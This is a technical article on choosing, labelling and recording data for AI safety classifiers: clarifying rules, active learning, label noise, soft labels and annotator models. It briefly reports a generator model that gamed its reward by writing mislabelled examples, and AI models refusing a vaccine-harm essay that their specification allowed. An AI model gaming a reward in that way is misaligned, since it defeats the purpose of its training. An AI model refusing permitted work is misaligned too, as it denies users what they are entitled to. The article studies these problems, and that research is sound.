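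These results come from 5,000 conversations that the researchers had not used to rewrite the rules, so agreement also improved beyond the cases behind the edits. But in the first two rows, a prohibition replaced a duty to act. It's debatable whether a soup recipe "discourages and opposes" torture, but it plainly doesn't promote torture, so it satisfies the new rule. The readings agree more partly because most ordinary replies now comply by default. A chatbot that says nothing against cruelty when a user boasts of it might also comply.

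He and colleagues asked seven people to check the rewritten rules, and most of them saw no substantial change in meaning in the versions in the table. People who compare two sentences side by side can miss a difference that matters only in particular cases, so it would be safer to show them the cases whose verdicts changed. He and colleagues also warn that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches what its author intended.

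An early version of Berlin and Swanda's harassment constitution had this problem. It wrongly flagged only 1.7% of the HarmBench requests that people considered harmless, but it missed 65% of those they considered harassment. Of the 26 misses, 17 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians, and the constitution explicitly excluded political criticism of public figures. A later version missed 48%.

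Judges can also agree because of their training rather than the rule, as Alloula and colleagues' judges seem to have done. A team can check for this by reversing a new ruling and seeing whether the verdicts on the affected cases reverse too. Judges can also share a reading that contradicts the rule, which a team will miss if it reviews only the cases where they disagree. For example, all the OpenAI models in Zhang and colleagues' study refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although no topic is off limits under the specification.

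### Rulings on disputed values

Some rulings fill a gap that nobody had thought about, while others take one side of an existing disagreement. Annotators who think it is wrong to deceive a patient about medicine may still follow the ruling on the sleeping tablet, and their labels would then agree without showing that they object.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* shows the difference between the two kinds of dispute. Two of its authors independently reviewed cases on which two AI models had disagreed under Bluesky's policy. The reviewers preferred the same model's decisions in 89% of cases about whether an image was merely sexual or pornographic, so one reading was usually better. They agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases about whether something was rude or acceptable, and in 60% on which model had better supported its decision from the policy. A ruling on rudeness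 would have to choose one reviewer's view over the other's.

Berlin and Swanda ran into the same limit. After refinement, their three strongest models still disagreed on 191 verdicts. They checked a sample by hand and found most of the conversations ambiguous. Each model cited a different, real provision of the constitution, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. More than 30 of the 191 involved role-play directed at real people. The constitution sets a general level of caution, such as "high" or "moderate", but the models interpreted these words differently.

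A team could settle this with a default, such as labelling role-play about a named private person unsafe unless the user says that the person has agreed to it. That default would block some harmless jokes between friends. Someone with the authority to set the rule should decide whether that is worse than allowing some harmful role-play, and give a reason. The team should also keep the verdicts from before the ruling, because later labels won't show that there was disagreement.

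Some vague clauses don't need a ruling. Lawmakers sometimes leave a standard broad on purpose, as He and colleagues point out, so that it can cover situations they didn't foresee. A precise rule written for sleeping tablets may produce silly results when applied to vitamins. Rulings are most valuable where the same dispute keeps coming up, and a case that appears once a year may be better left to a person.

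### Held-out cases and expert adjudication

A long list of rulings can resolve the disputes that produced it but do little for new ones. A held-out check shows whether judges also agree on cases that did not influence the rulings. Berlin and Swanda tested their constitutions on HarmBench and on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, after refining them on customer data and other public collections. Once a team writes a ruling in response to a held-out case, that case can no longer serve as a test.

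A random held-out sample will contain few of the requests that the new rulings cover, so the team should sample those separately.

Agreement on held-out cases can't show that the rule draws the line in the right place, however many cases there are. He and colleagues' rewritten rules passed a held-out test of agreement, but the ban on mentioning medicine and food together would also pass. To check where the line should be, the team needs people who know what the rule is meant to achieve. They should label a sample before they see the judges' verdicts, and the sample should include cases on which the judges agreed.

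Whether these experts have the written rule in front of them affects what we can learn from their labels. The annotators in Berlin and Swanda's study worked from the constitutions, so their agreement with judges who read the same documents shows that both could follow the text, but not that the text is right. If an expert knows the rule's purpose but hasn't read its wording, disagreement with the judges may reveal a wrong ruling. If an expert applies the wording exactly, disagreement can instead reveal that the judges don't follow it.

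Experts can't settle every case either. Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists with relevant expertise to label texts on climate security or fiscal policy. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts that divided the AI models least, but only 60% of the time on those that divided the models most, the same rate as the three researchers. A team that asks only one expert about such a case will get a confident answer that another expert might reject. At least two experts should therefore label each disputed case independently. If they still disagree after reading each other's reasons, the team has to choose a default or record the case as contested.

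## Choosing which cases to label for training

Once the rule is clear, a team can buy labels to train a classifier and has to choose which cases to label. The simplest method is to pick cases at random. Active learning instead picks cases where a model is uncertain or several models disagree. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) lists three assumptions behind the usual form of active learning: each case has one correct label, the annotator always gives that label, and every case costs the same to label. Clear cases nearly meet these assumptions, but active learning mostly selects borderline cases, which often meet none of them.

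### Uncertainty sampling and query by committee

Uncertainty sampling, which Lewis and Gale proposed for text classifiers in 1994, uses one model:

1. Label a small random sample and train a classifier on it.
2. Score a large pool of unlabelled cases with the classifier.
3. Send annotators the cases whose scores are closest to 0.5.
4. Retrain the classifier on all the labels so far, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

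In the sleeping-tablet example, annotators would get the question about the father, because its score of 0.46 is the closest to 0.5.

Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992, selects cases on which several models disagree. In one common version, the team trains each model on a different random subset of the labeled cases, then sends annotators the cases where the models' votes split most evenly, as measured by Gini impurity. A team could use AI judges as the committee, but the judges may disagree because their thresholds differ, which reveals little about what the classifier still has to learn.

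Both methods can waste labels when a team labels hundreds of cases at a time. A classifier that is unsure about one question on crushing tablets will be just as unsure about 50 rewordings of it, though a few labels would probably settle them all. To limit this repetition, the algorithm in *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) selects data for diversity as well as usefulness. A cruder fix is to group similar cases and cap the number of labels per group.

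### How many labels a good choice can save

Choosing which cases to label saves the most labels when a single boundary separates safe from unsafe cases and the labels have no noise. Suppose cases are spread evenly along a severity scale from 0 to 100, and every case above some unknown point is unsafe. After 100 random labels, the boundary lies between the most severe case labeled safe and the least severe case labeled unsafe. That gap averages about 2 points, and its midpoint is within 1 point of the boundary about 86% of the time.

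Binary search can find the same boundary with seven labels. The team first labels a case at 50. If it is safe, the boundary is higher and the next case is at 75; if it is unsafe, the next case is at 25. Each label halves the range, so seven labels reduce it to 100/128, or about 0.8 points. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) explains that, in general, the number of random labels needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error rate, while the number of chosen labels grows with log(1/ε). An error rate of 0.1% would take about 1,000 random labels or 10 chosen ones.

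Few real problems are this simple. Dasgupta showed in 2005 that finding an interval can take about as many labels with active learning as without it, and that most kinds of classifier that interest theorists share this problem (recounted in Hanneke and Yang, 2014, *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*). Suppose the unsafe cases occupy an interval 1 point wide somewhere on the scale, such as requests that use a new slang term for a drug. Until the team labels a case inside the interval, every label is "safe" and rules out only a small part of the scale. Finding the interval can take 100 labels, however cleverly the team chooses them. Rare harms that the classifier doesn't yet recognise are more like this interval than like the single boundary.

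### How noise reduces the saving

Binary search also depends on every answer being right. If each of seven answers has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all seven are right is only 70%. One early mistake sends the search into the wrong half of the scale.

A team can ask several annotators about each case and take the majority verdict. Call an annotator's answer wrong if it differs from the one that most annotators would give, and suppose this happens independently with probability p. Hoeffding's bound, a standard result in probability, limits how often a majority of n answers is wrong:

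P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2n(½ − p)²)

To bring this down to 5%, the team needs

n = ln(20) / [2(½ − p)²] ≈ 1.5 / (½ − p)²

The bound gives about 10 labels if 10% of answers are wrong and about 150 if 40% are. An exact calculation lowers these to 3 and about 67, but the 40% case still needs many times as many labels.

Active learning leads the team to label borderline cases, which need many labels to settle. In the threshold model from earlier, with the line at severity 5, about 10% of annotators give the wrong answer at severity 6.3 and 40% do at 5.25. Close to the line, halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to settle a case.

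Finding the majority label is also less useful for the noisiest cases, where annotators are closely split. If 90% of annotators call a case unsafe, a classifier that calls it safe disagrees with 90% of them instead of 10%, a difference of 80 percentage points. If 60% call it unsafe, the difference is only 20 points. Hanneke and Yang's proposed active-learning method therefore estimates how much the labels on a case vary and stops requesting labels for very noisy cases.

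The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures how far active learning can narrow its search. Take every classifier that differs from the best available one on at most a share r of cases. Some cases will divide these classifiers, and θ compares the share of such cases with r:

θ = the largest value, over all r, of (share of cases that divide the classifiers) / r

For a single boundary, the classifiers within r of the best one have boundaries at most r above or below the best one's boundary. They disagree only in that strip, which has width 2r, so θ is 2. For the pocket, a classifier that misses the real pocket and flags a tiny spot somewhere else differs from the best one on barely more than 1% of cases. Such a classifier exists for every spot on the scale, so for every case, some of these classifiers disagree, and θ is about 100. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) describes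 active learning as easy when good classifiers disagree on only a small fraction of cases.

Without noise, according to *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011), about θ × d labels are enough to halve the region where the remaining classifiers disagree. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of classifier is, which is 1 for a single boundary and 2 for an interval. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021) gives the corresponding total when labels are noisy:

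chosen labels ≈ θ × d × (ν²/ε² + log(1/ε))

The best classifier has an error rate of ν, partly because of label noise, and the team accepts an extra error of ε. If cases are chosen at random, a standard bound on the number of labels needed is roughly d × (ν/ε² + 1/ε). The table applies both formulas to a single boundary, with ε at 1%. The formulas omit constants, so the ratios are more informative than the counts.

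| Error rate of the best classifier | Chosen labels | Random labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 100 | 11 |
| 5% | 59 | 600 | 10 |
| 15% | 460 | 1,600 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 1,800 | 3,100 | 1.7 |

If the team wanted an extra error of only 0.1%, the ratio in the first row would rise to about 72, but the ratio in the third row would stay near 3.4. The third row may be realistic for difficult safety cases. OpenAI's mental-health experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If their errors were independent, each expert's error rate would be about 13% to 18%.

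A better algorithm can't entirely remove this labelling cost. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) cites lower bounds by Kääriäinen and by Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, which show that in the worst case, the share of cases an algorithm must have labelled is proportional to the best classifier's error rate. For less extreme noise, Hanneke and Yang assume a limit on how many cases can split annotators almost evenly. They prove that the best active learning method then eventually needs fewer labels than random sampling, except at the extreme settings of that limit.

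### Uncertainty that more labels can reduce

A classifier can be unsure because it has seen too few similar cases or because the people who labelled similar cases disagreed. More labels of the same kind mainly help with the lack of examples. BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, is a score that Houlsby and colleagues proposed in 2011 to separate the two. It uses a committee of models, each of which gives a probability p that a case is unsafe:

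H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

BALD = H(average p) − average H(p)

H is entropy in bits, which is 0 when a model gives a label a probability of 0% or 100%, and 1 when it gives 50%. BALD is high when each model's probability is near 0% or 100% but the models predict different labels.

| Case | Model 1 | Model 2 | H(average p) | Average H(p) | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking one's own tablet with yoghurt | 2% | 2% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
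| The father who spits out his tablet | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A request that uses new slang for a drug | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Uncertainty sampling would rank the father's question and the slang request equally, because the average probability for both is 50%. BALD scores the father's question at 0 bits and the slang request at about 0.71 bits. A few labels on the slang request would show which model is right, but the father's question needs a ruling on consent.

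This works only if the probabilities match how often the models are right, and classifiers are often overconfident. Suppose annotator A labelled most of the consent questions used to train one model, and annotator B labelled most of those used to train the other. The models might then give the father's question 95% and 5%, and BALD would select it even though more single labels can't settle it. A team can guard against this by having several people label a sample of the highest-scoring cases. If the annotators split too, the team would need to work on the rule before the classifier. BALD also misses any error that all the models make confidently, because the score is then close to 0.

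Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé proposed another approach in 2023, which Gruber and colleagues describe. It first trains a model to predict how much annotators will disagree on each case, then selects the cases where that prediction differs most from the classifier's uncertainty. It would pick the slang request, where the classifier is uncertain but people are not, and skip the father's question, which is hard for both. It would also pick cases where people disagree but the classifier is confident.

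### Hard cases and wrong labels

A mislabelled case looks hard because a model's correct answer counts as an error. Methods that favour hard cases therefore tend to select mislabelled ones. Swayamdipta and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with dataset cartography, which tracks a model's confidence in each case's given label during training. Ambiguous cases, where confidence fluctuated, were the most useful for performance on unfamiliar data, while many cases where it stayed low were mislabelled. Easy cases mattered too, because models trained on a small set of only ambiguous cases sometimes failed to learn.

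A year later, *Mind Your Outliers*, by Karamcheti and colleagues, tested active learning on questions about images and found that a wide range of methods did no better than random selection. The methods kept choosing groups of questions that the models couldn't learn to answer, such as those that required outside knowledge. Active learning worked better once the researchers removed these groups from the pool.

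Theory on data pruning, which removes cases from a set that already has labels, supports the same conclusion. When labels are noiseless and plentiful, keeping the cases nearest the boundary gives more information per case. When data is scarce, keeping the easy cases works better. The gain also breaks down if the model that ranks the cases is inaccurate and the team prunes too much.

Some developers of safety classifiers now filter out the hardest cases. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) describe one such filter in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. They train a small model and calculate its loss on every training case. The loss is high when the model gives the case's label a low probability. They drop the 20% of cases with the highest loss as likely mistakes, and from the rest keep those with above-average loss as "hard but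 learnable". They then use these cases to train a larger model to write new examples for the classifier.

Ilin and colleagues acknowledge that the 20% cutoff is a rule of thumb. If 5% of the labels are wrong and a team drops 20% of cases, at least three quarters of the dropped cases were labeled correctly. Some of these will be rare kinds of harm, since a small model that has seen only three examples of a kind will probably have a high loss on all three. The team could avoid this by having a person check a sample of the high-loss cases in each category before it drops any.

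Ilin and colleagues also tested another cleaning method, which looks for a distinct group of high-loss cases and has no fixed cutoff. F1 rose on all four test sets, but not all of the gain is evidence of a better classifier. F1 rose from 0.632 to 0.648 on OpenAI's moderation set and from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat. But the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases at every threshold, fell slightly on both. This suggests that the classifier's effective threshold shifted. On HarmBench, F1 rose from 0.85 to 0.99, but HarmBench has only unsafe prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 1. The best evidence for the method comes from WildGuard's test set, where F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.87 and the ranking also improved.

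They also tried rewarding a model for writing examples that the classifier found difficult, but this failed. The model soon learned to write unsafe text when the label was supposed to be "safe", and the reverse, because a wrong label is the easiest way to make an example difficult.

### Results for safety classifiers

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), of NVIDIA, tested in *Safety Through Reasoning* whether more training on difficult cases improves a safety classifier. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on the public collection WildGuardMix to write out its reasoning before each verdict. They then ran it four times on every training case, and it was right all four times on 85% of them. They counted a case as difficult if the model got it right in two or three of the four runs. They added extra copies of these cases to the training data and trained the model again. Average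 F1 across the safety benchmarks rose from 0.841 to 0.848.

Even that small gain may come from the additional training rather than the choice of cases, because the comparison has no second round of training on random cases. Another version of the classifier, which learned to answer half the cases without reasoning, reached 0.846 to 0.847 without any selection. Further training on difficult cases barely changed F1 on tests with unfamiliar safety policies (0.878 before, 0.875 after). Reinforcement learning on the difficult cases lowered the overall score.

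The filter is also rough. If the classifier has a 50% chance of being right on a case, it will be right in two or three of four runs only 62.5% of the time. Another 31% of the time, it will be right in one run or none, and the filter will leave the case out as if it were mislabelled.

By contrast, random sampling did well. A model trained on 5,000 random cases scored 0.842, the same as the full set to within 0.001. Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the test with four random samples of each size:

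| Random training cases | Average F1 | Standard deviation across samples |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.746 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.003 |
| 2,500 | 0.828 | 0.004 |
| 5,000 | 0.840 | 0.005 |

Adding more random cases barely helped once there were 5,000, which is when difficult cases should help most. But the difficult cases in this study were copies of cases the model had already seen. New labels on unfamiliar cases might have helped more.

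Changing how a model trains can matter more than choosing its data. When Sreedhar and colleagues trained a model on one set of 500 cases for 50 passes instead of the usual five, it scored 0.828, matching models trained with five times as many labels. Outside safety, Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, found that active learning with few labels improved results by 1% to 4% over random sampling. Data augmentation, which makes altered copies of labelled cases, and semi-supervised learning, which also uses unlabelled ones, improved them by up to 60%. Active learning still helped a little on top of these methods, so Werner and colleagues recommend adding it last.

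Google Research (2025) reports a far larger saving in labels in its work on unsafe advertisements, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, which the blogger joejoe1313 (2025) summarises. A language model first labels a large pool of cases with few or no examples to guide it. Clustering then finds cases that are close together but have opposite labels, and experts label those cases. The team fine-tunes the model on the results and repeats the process, using Cohen's kappa to track the model's agreement with the experts. Over five or six rounds, 250 to 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 crowd labels, a reduction of about 220 to 400 times, and the larger model's agreement with the experts was 55% to 65% higher than before. The 10,000x in the title is the largest reduction Google has achieved in production systems.

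The experiment changed both who labelled the cases and which cases they labelled. Google's title credits the quality of the labels, while joejoe1313 credits the focus on the decision boundary. Expert labels alone could have produced a large gain, because the test measured agreement with experts. Suppose the crowd draws the line at 55 on the 100-point scale and the experts draw it at 50. A classifier trained on 100,000 crowd labels would place its line almost exactly at 55 and disagree with the experts on 5% of cases. A classifier trained on expert labels for 100 randomly chosen cases would usually place its line within 1 point of the experts' line.

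Two more comparisons would separate the effect of expert labeling from the effect of choosing borderline cases. Experts could label the same number of cases that aren't borderline, and crowd workers could label the borderline ones. If violations are rare, a purely random sample of 450 ads would contain too few of them for a fair test, so the experts should get equal numbers of ads the first model classified as safe and as unsafe. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the result is good evidence that a few hundred careful labels help, but weak evidence that choosing borderline cases does.

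### Dividing 10,000 training labels

None of these experiments compares ways to divide a whole budget. The split below is a starting point for a team that is training a new classifier for a general chatbot and has already clarified the rule and set aside labels for evaluation.

| Cases | Labels | Main argument for them | Main argument against more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | 3,000 | They include problems that nobody thought to look for | Almost all are harmless |
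| Suspected rare harm | 3,500 | They supply enough harmful examples to learn from | They come from searches that miss unfamiliar harms |
| Borderline cases | 2,000 | They show the classifier where the line is | Their labels are noisy, and many need several |
| Adversarial cases | 1,500 | They show how users disguise harmful requests | The label is often known before the rewrite |

**Random traffic.** With 3,000 random cases, a team has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any problem that affects 1 in 1,000 requests. Spending the whole budget on random cases would only extend that 95% chance to problems that affect about 1 in 3,300. Random cases also correct confident errors that uncertainty sampling and BALD would never select. But the 5,000 random cases that worked well for Sreedhar and colleagues came from a collection with many harmful prompts. In real traffic, 3,000 random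 messages might include only one or two with signs of suicidal thinking.

**Suspected rare harm.** A team can find likely examples of a rare harm through user reports, keyword searches and an existing classifier's scores. If one in five of these suspects is harmful, labeling 3,500 of them yields 700 harmful cases. If only 0.05% of traffic is harmful, finding 700 cases by random sampling would take 1.4 million labels. The 2,800 harmless suspects are also useful for training, because they are innocent requests that resemble harmful ones. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), at Google, had too few examples of ads that become offensive only next to a particular search query, so they looked for borderline ones.

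The 2,000 labels could cover 2,000 borderline cases once or 400 five times. Five labels help most when annotators are wrong moderately often. If 25% of answers are wrong, a majority of five is wrong about 10% of the time. If 40% are wrong, the majority is still wrong 32% of the time. So it makes sense to start with two labels per case, add more where they differ, and stop at five. If the annotators are still split, the team can record the proportion who chose each answer as a soft label.

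The best borderline cases are often ones that confuse the classifier but not people. "How do I hide my dog's tablet in his food?" looks like the father's question, but almost everyone would call it safe. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a set of safety classifiers for AI agents from Ant Group, is trained on many such look-alikes. Language models write a risky example and a similar harmless one together, and the pipeline discards any example whose intended label differs from the one a second model gives it.

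**Adversarial cases.** If a person has already labelled a request as harmful, a disguised version usually deserves the same label. Annotators then only have to check that the rewrite kept the request's meaning, and the experience with Ilin and colleagues' generator shows why they should. Sreedhar and colleagues also found that a model trained on Aegis 2.0, which has simpler prompts, scored 0.846, slightly above the 0.841 for one trained on WildGuardMix, which has more jailbreak attempts. But a fixed benchmark can't adapt to the classifier as an attacker would, so some of the budget should go to new attacks against each retrained version.

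Developers have used similar mixtures for years. In 2022, Markov and colleagues described how OpenAI chose production data for its moderation classifier by combining random samples, samples with high scores for a harm category and samples with scores near 0.5. *SingGuard-NSFA* limits look-alikes to at most one per risky example. Across its five categories of risky user requests, look-alikes make up 11% to 33% of the harmless or off-category examples. The rest are ordinary harmless requests and examples of other risks.

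A mixture like this has a much higher share of harmful cases than real traffic, which inflates the classifier's scores. Suppose 20% of the training cases are harmful but only 1% of traffic is. If the training cases differ from traffic only in that share, a score of 0.5 corresponds to about a 4% chance of harm in real traffic. The team can weight the training cases to match traffic, or correct for the difference when it sets the threshold.

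It is safer to spend the first 5,000 labels in these proportions and then test which kinds of case are helping. The team can retrain the classifier four times, each time leaving out one kind and replacing it with repeats of the others to keep the amount of training the same. Each version needs several training runs and separate tests on rare harms, borderline cases and attacks, because a large change in a small category may barely move average F1. If the standard deviation is 0.005 per run, a difference of 0.007 is about one standard error when comparing two single runs, and about three when comparing two averages of nine runs. The team can then spend the remaining 5,000 labels on the kinds of case whose removal lowered performance most.

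## Recording labels for cases that stay contested

Some cases will divide annotators no matter how clear the rule is. Suppose a user asks for a comic story about a named colleague who makes a fool of himself at an office party. Five annotators apply a clarified harassment rule. Three call the request unsafe and two call it safe. The team can record that vote in five ways.

| Way of recording the case | What the classifier learns from |
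|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Unsafe", exactly as after a 5–0 vote |
| Dropping the case | Nothing |
| Soft label | 60% unsafe |
| Annotator model | Five labels, each tied to the person who gave it |
| Third class | "Contested" |

The team can produce any of these records from the individual votes, but most of the records don't preserve the votes. The team should therefore store every vote with an annotator ID and the rule version, whichever record it trains on.

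### Majority votes and dropped cases

A majority vote works well when one answer is right and the disagreement comes from slips, but when people really are divided, a small panel can easily land on the less common view. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) cites ChaosNLI, where collecting 100 votes per sentence pair overturned the original majority label on 25% of the selected pairs from one source and 32% of those from another. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) adds that majority labels force a model to express false confidence on ambiguous cases.

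Dropping contested cases from training data avoids false confidence but removes the examples that would determine exactly where a classifier draws its line. If a team drops everything between severity 4 and 6, a classifier that draws its line at 4.1 fits the remaining data as well as one that draws it at 5.9. Dropping contested cases from an evaluation makes the task easier. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests AI judges on human-rights questions, leaves "partially aligned" and "not applicable" replies out of its main comparison and analyses them separately. Its main scores, on 3,356 question–reply pairs, therefore apply only to replies that people had placed on one side or the other.

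### Soft labels

A soft label records the proportion p of annotators who called a case unsafe. If the classifier predicts a probability q, the usual training loss is

loss = −p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

The slope of this loss with respect to q is

(q − p) / [q × (1 − q)]

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest when the classifier predicts the annotators' proportion, which is 0.6 for the 3–2 vote.

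| Predicted probability of "unsafe" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the classifier moves towards certainty, while with the soft label it rises once the classifier goes past 60%. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains AI judges with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the annotators' proportions to the judge's. This equals the soft-label loss minus a constant, so the same prediction minimises both.

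Soft labels need no special software. The loss for the 3–2 vote is the average of five ordinary losses, three for the label "unsafe" and two for "safe", so a team can enter the case five times with a weight of one fifth each. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) tested a similar method, with one weighted copy of a case for each distinct label. (The weights printed in the paper would favour the rarer label, presumably by mistake.) When each simulated annotator was right 60% of the time, keeping the split did at least as well as a majority vote and usually better. At 80%, it had no advantage.

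Other evidence is mixed. A 2019 study cited by Gruber and colleagues found that soft labels helped image classifiers cope with unfamiliar kinds of image. On HateXplain, training on vote shares barely changed how often the classifier matched the majority, but that measure doesn't capture how well it predicts a split vote.

A soft-label score is also harder to interpret, because 0.6 can reflect either a real split among people or too few similar training cases. The proportion also depends on who voted, and five crowd workers from one country may not represent a chatbot's users. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that a judge should learn the spread of preferences in a defined target population.

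### Another label on an old case, or a first label on a new one

Sheng and colleagues were among the first to study this choice systematically. They took 12 data sets with known answers and simulated annotators who were each right with probability r. The majority of 2N + 1 annotators is then right with probability

Σ C(2N + 1, i) × r^(2N + 1 − i) × (1 − r)^i, summed over i from 0 to N

Here i is the number of wrong votes, and C(2N + 1, i) is the number of ways those votes can be distributed among the annotators. Three votes raise accuracy to 78% if r is 0.7 and to 97% if r is 0.9, where further votes can add little.

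Whether that improvement is worth more than a new case depends on how much the classifier still gains from new cases. On a mushroom data set, with r at 0.6 and 100 cases already labelled, repeat labels improved the classifier more than new cases did. With r at 0.8 and only 50 cases labelled, new cases improved it more. Repeat labels eventually stopped helping there because a classifier can learn only so much from 50 cases, even with perfect labels.

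Repeat labels are also worth buying when cases are expensive to obtain. If a new case costs three times as much as a label, a case with one label costs four units and a case with five labels costs eight. With these costs and r = 0.6, Sheng and colleagues found that five labels per case with a majority vote gave better classifiers for the same money on 11 of the 12 data sets, and tied on the other. Ordinary chatbot traffic costs almost nothing to collect, so labels are better spent on new cases. An attack that took an expert an afternoon to write is a better candidate for repeat labels.

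Repeatedly relabelling the cases with the most even votes is a mistake. A 60–40 vote is more even than a 2–1 vote, but it gives much stronger evidence about which side is in the majority. If every underlying proportion was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the apparent majority is wrong is 31% after a 2–1 vote and about 2% after a 60–40 vote. Sheng and colleagues combined this probability with the classifier's own uncertainty to choose cases for relabelling. This gave an average accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when they relabelled all cases equally and 78.8% when they used only the classifier's uncertainty.

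These experiments assume that every case has one true label, that annotators err independently and that all cases are equally hard. Under those assumptions, a 600–400 vote settles the answer. For the office-party story, the same vote would show that people are divided, and another label would add almost no information.

### How many raters a case needs

Five votes say very little about the size of a split. If the population is split 60/40, a panel of five votes 3–2 for "unsafe" 35% of the time, and if it is split 50/50, it does so 31% of the time. For an 80% chance of telling a proportion p from an even split at the 5% significance level, the number of raters needed is roughly

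n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

This gives 194 raters for a 60/40 split, 47 for 70/30 and about 20 for 80/20. The earlier figure of 67 votes for a 60/40 split was for a weaker goal, a 95% chance that the majority falls on the right side.

Few training cases justify 194 labels. If the true proportion is 60%, a classifier that predicts 50% has a loss only 0.02 above the minimum. A few raters can tell near-consensus from a serious split, which is usually enough for training.

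Evaluations may need more raters per item. Three to five is common, according to Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real ratings to compare a simulated model that rates as people do against a copy with 30% of its ratings scrambled, then looked for the smallest number of ratings that reliably showed the copy was worse.

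| Data set | Measure | Total ratings | Best number of raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (chatbot safety) | Accuracy against the majority label | 5,000 | 40 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | Average gap between rating proportions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxic comments | Accuracy against the majority label | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxic comments | Average gap between rating proportions | 1,000 | 20 |

The best number of raters per item ranges from 1 to 100, depending on the evaluation. Measures that use the whole spread of ratings tend to need more. The same group's earlier work recommended more than ten. However, 1,000 ratings with 100 raters per item cover only ten conversations. That is enough to detect scrambling that affects every conversation, but it would probably miss a fault that appears in one conversation in 50.

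A strict rater is strict on every item, so 20 labels from one person carry less information than 20 from different people. For the toxic comments, which the same raters had labelled in batches of 20, Pandita and colleagues needed 500 ratings to compare accuracy when they ignored the batches, but 2,500 when they accounted for them.

### Active learning when people disagree

Gruber and colleagues describe how active learning would have to change if disagreement is partly legitimate. The classifier would train on proportions, with a loss like the one above. The selection step would choose between labeling a new case and getting another label on an old one, an option the usual methods don't offer. It would also choose who gives the next label, because a fifth crowd worker and a member of the group that the story mocks may add different information. The team would have to separate mistakes from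 real differences before trusting a proportion.

One study they cite uses a second round of labelling for this last step. Annotators explain their labels, then judge whether the explanations are valid. If one of the two "safe" votes on the office-party story came with the explanation "no real person is named", the team could discard that vote as a misreading, leaving a 3–1 split.

Gruber and colleagues also describe a richer kind of label, which records a distribution over possible proportions. A 3–2 vote and a 60–40 vote both give a soft label of 60%, but the distribution would be wider after the 3–2 vote, and a selection method could use that width to identify which cases still need raters. They call this the least studied kind of label, and they ran no experiments on the revised loop.

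### A model of each annotator

The oldest annotator models estimate how often each person makes each kind of mistake, an approach that Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979. Suppose earlier cases suggest that the three annotators who called the story unsafe are each right 60% of the time, and the two who called it safe are each right 90% of the time. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the errors are independent, the odds of unsafe against safe are

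0.6³ × 0.1² : 0.4³ × 0.9² = 1 : 24

The model would overrule the majority with 96% confidence. That is sensible if the three were careless, but if they hold a different view of humiliation, the model treats their view as an error.

*BayesJudge* (2026) allows for both real disagreement and reporting error. People and AI judges choose between two answers, A and B, or give a third verdict for ties and ambiguity. In the model, each person forms a verdict drawn from a distribution specific to the case, then reports it with some chance of error. The model assumes that a person's error pattern is the same on every case, which would fail for an annotator who labels violence more carefully than fraud.

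A second kind of annotator model predicts how each person would label a new case. LeWiDi 2025, a competition on learning from disagreement, included this as one task and predicting the soft label as another (*BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025). Gruber and colleagues describe a 2023 system by Wang and Plank that uses such a model to choose both the next case and the person to label it. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead shows a language model examples of one evaluator's labels, reasoning and behaviour in the labelling tool, and has it imitate that evaluator.

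These models can show patterns that a soft label can't, such as the same two annotators casting the "safe" votes in every dispute about workplace humour. They need many labels from each person, so a team whose crowd workers label 20 cases each and leave can't build one. *PersonaJudge* used 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, about 130 each.

### Judges that predict the spread of human verdicts

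If an AI judge could predict how people would split, a team could get soft labels without paying five annotators for every case. Counting votes from several models is not a reliable substitute for human votes. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a study in which the spread of models' labels only partly matched the spread among people, and results varied by model.

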